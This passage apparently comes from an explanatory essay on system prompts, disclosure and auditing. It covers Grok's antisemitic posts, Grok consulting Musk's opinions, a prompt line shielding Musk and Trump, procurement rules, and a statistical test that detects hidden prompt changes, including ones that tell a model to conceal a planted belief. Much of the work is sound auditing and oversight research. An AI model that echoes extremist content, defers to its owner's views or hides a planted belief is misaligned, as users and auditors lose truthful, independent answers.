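The faulty update was live for 16 hours, which puts the shutdown at about 3 pm Pacific time. Since xAI had noticed the replies that morning, at least three hours seem to have passed before it stopped them. xAI could have stopped the faulty instructions sooner by restoring the previous day's code and prompt, then run the ablations afterwards.

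### Comparing xAI's account with the press reports

Czopek connected the posts with the published "politically incorrect" line before xAI's explanation appeared. The two explanations are compatible. An ablation shows the effect of removing one line while the rest of the prompt stays the same, so the published line may have made the outdated ones more harmful. Separating their effects would require testing the four combinations in the earlier table, and xAI's description of its ablations includes no rates for any version.

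Engadget reports that some Nazi references appeared without any prompting, which fits poorly with xAI's explanation that Grok was echoing users. In Ha (2025), *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist & antisemitic posts*, the historian Angus Johnston calls the claim that users manipulated Grok "easily falsified". Ha also notes that xAI did not address reports that Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions.

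xAI later acknowledged that behaviour. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the company said that when users asked for Grok's opinion, the model reasoned that an AI has none and searched for what xAI or Musk had said. This explanation involves no instruction to consult Musk, so nobody could have predicted the behaviour by looking for such a line in the prompt. xAI responded with a new line requiring independent analysis, and Willison could link to the exact edit on GitHub.

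### Forty-one political questions

Published prompts also let outsiders run experiments. The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, using system prompts that xAI had used at different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics under the 16 May prompt, but named the left under the 6 July prompt.

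By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the newspaper, as quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The Decoder's summary mentions only that Grok still leaned left on social topics and omits the shift.

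A single average would have hidden much of this. If 21 answers moved right and 14 moved left, McNemar's test gives $(7-1)^2/35 = 1.0$, far below the 3.84 needed for a significant net shift. The test ignores how far each answer moved, but it shows why the results by topic are more informative than the total.

A version of Grok for businesses, which ran without these prompts, gave more neutral answers. The Decoder takes this as evidence that the slant in the public version was a deliberate editorial choice. The comparison suggests that the prompts caused much of the slant, but it is weaker evidence that xAI intended the whole pattern, since Musk had complained that Grok was too "woke", yet a third of the answers moved the other way. xAI also replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July, so the comparison across dates isolates the effect of the prompts only if the reporters used the same model throughout.

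### What a published prompt shows

The Grok case is a good argument for disclosure. Journalists could criticise the new lines about the media within days, and researchers could compare the company's stated commitment to neutrality with what it had told the model. A public record of changes also makes it harder for a company to deny having changed a politically sensitive instruction.

But a published prompt may not be all that the model receives, as the outdated July instructions showed. Changing the text also doesn't always change the behaviour. In February 2025, an xAI employee added a line to Grok's prompt telling it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed the line after users found it, but The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* reports that Grok's answers to the same questions stayed softer than before. Something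 else may have been affecting the answers, or the original answers may have been partly due to chance.

*Prompt Governance?* gives this objection broader support. Neumann and colleagues searched for work from 2022 to 2025, narrowed 923 records to 287 papers, and noted every distinct claim about what system-level instructions achieve. They grouped the claims under eight goals and recorded whether each supported or questioned its goal. The table gives examples for five of the goals.

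| Goal | Claims in favour | Claims against |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with stated values | Explicit values reduce unsafe outputs | Models follow their built-in values more reliably than those a user defines |
| Performance | Specific prompts raise accuracy | System prompts have no measurable effect |
| Stability | Stated priorities keep behaviour consistent | Instructions become unreliable over several turns |
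| Security | Defensive prompts block many attacks | A system prompt can be enough to remove safeguards |
| Auditability | Documentation lets auditors trace decisions | Frequent edits make it hard to reconstruct the version in use |

The review lists claims without weighing the evidence for each, so readers cannot tell from it which side is right. Some of the contradictions probably arise because the papers tested different models and tasks. That is still a problem for anyone judging a product by its prompt, because an effect found in one model may be absent in another.

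Neumann and colleagues warn of a "compliance illusion", in which a prompt appears to satisfy a principle but the system behaves differently. For example, a firm could have published the anti-bias prompts from Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments and looked exemplary, even though gaps between groups appeared when those prompts were used.

Companies also keep prompts secret to protect commercial information and to make attacks harder. Secrecy offers limited protection, since researchers who tried to extract hidden prompts had consistently high success rates, according to the review. A builder should assume that users will eventually see the prompt, and should keep passwords and private data out of it. Publishing the prompt is then usually worthwhile, if the builder also publishes test results and a dated list of changes.

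### What governments ask for

Executive Order 14319, from July 2025, allows US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can show compliance with the neutrality rule by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations.

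A memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget in December 2025 turned the order into guidance. It allows agencies to request information about training, evaluations, a vendor's own controls and changes by third parties. Neumann and colleagues point out that system prompts appear in all of these categories except evaluations. They infer that the memorandum is based on the assumption that inspecting the text is enough. That inference may be too strong, since agencies can also request evaluations, but the guidance does not require anyone to test what a disclosed prompt does.

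The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to the AI Act. For models that pose systemic risk, the provider describes the intended behaviour in a specification that includes the system prompt, and evaluators receive this specification. However, the Code doesn't require version numbers, a log of changes or a new evaluation after an edit. It also doesn't address products to which several companies may each add instructions. Neumann and colleagues recommend covering every company's instructions, documenting every change and setting test thresholds that a prompt must meet before release.

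The American rules changed again in autumn 2026, when the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, issued a clause on 28 September that took effect on 19 October. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), it requires notice of changes to the model and applies even to contractors who don't control the underlying model. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the clause drops most references to "unbiased AI principles" and calls for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. The government may run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content".

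In FedScoop's *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that the last phrase could mean very different things to different people. Better testing cannot solve this, because the clause lets the government of the day set much of the standard for judging outputs.

The Defense Department followed with contract templates in a memo dated 20 October. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) reports that the templates implement the December memorandum, which lists system prompts among the controls that a third-party vendor may have to reveal. Contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a suspect output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*. Outputs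 can therefore serve as evidence under both new policies. But a prompt can change several times in 15 business days, as Grok's did in July 2025, so a contractor can investigate a notice properly only if it stored the version of the prompt that produced the output.

### Detecting a change from outputs alone

An auditor who can't see the prompt can still check whether a system's answers have changed. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) adapts a statistical test that Levin and colleagues designed to detect whether two systems use the same prompt.

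1. The auditor asks a fixed set of questions on a topic, several times each, and repeats this at a later date.
2. A program converts every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. The program averages the embeddings for each date, giving $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, and computes their similarity:

$$s = \frac{\mu_1 \cdot \mu_2}{\lVert\mu_1\rVert\,\lVert\mu_2\rVert}$$

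4. It mixes the two sets of answers to each question, divides them at random into two new groups and computes the similarity again. It does this many times.

If nothing has changed, the dates are arbitrary labels, so the random divisions should look much like the real one. The p-value is the share of random divisions with a similarity of $s$ or lower. A value below 0.05 triggers an alarm. Shuffling within each question prevents differences between questions from counting as a change.

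Kröger and Barkett tested this on GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Some altered prompts gave the model a religious outlook. Others made it believe a conspiracy theory and told it not to mention the belief, while the questions covered only general politics. The method detected 407 of 417 altered prompts and raised false alarms for 5 of 183 unaltered ones. It also detected a conservative Christian outlook added to Grok 4's much longer published prompt in all 37 trials, but these trials all used the same handwritten edit, so they provide little evidence about other changes to long prompts.

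An alarm shows that the answers have changed, but not in which direction or why. Earlier work found that even typing errors in a system prompt could trigger the test. A new model could also trigger it, though the experiments covered only edits to prompts. After an alarm, an auditor therefore needs a second test that measures direction, such as the Times's political questions, and someone with access to the system has to find the cause.

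Repeated monitoring also produces false alarms. An auditor who checks ten independent topics with a significance threshold of 0.05 has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in each round, since $1 - 0.95^{10} = 0.40$. Lowering the threshold to 0.005 reduces this to about 5% but makes subtle changes harder to detect.

A firm that buys its scoring stage from a vendor can check for changes in the same way, by rescoring a fixed set of CVs. Scores are numbers, so the firm can compare them without embeddings. If the set includes paired CVs, the firm can see whether a change favours one group. It should audit the first batch for bias before relying on the system, because a bias present from the start will not show up as a change.
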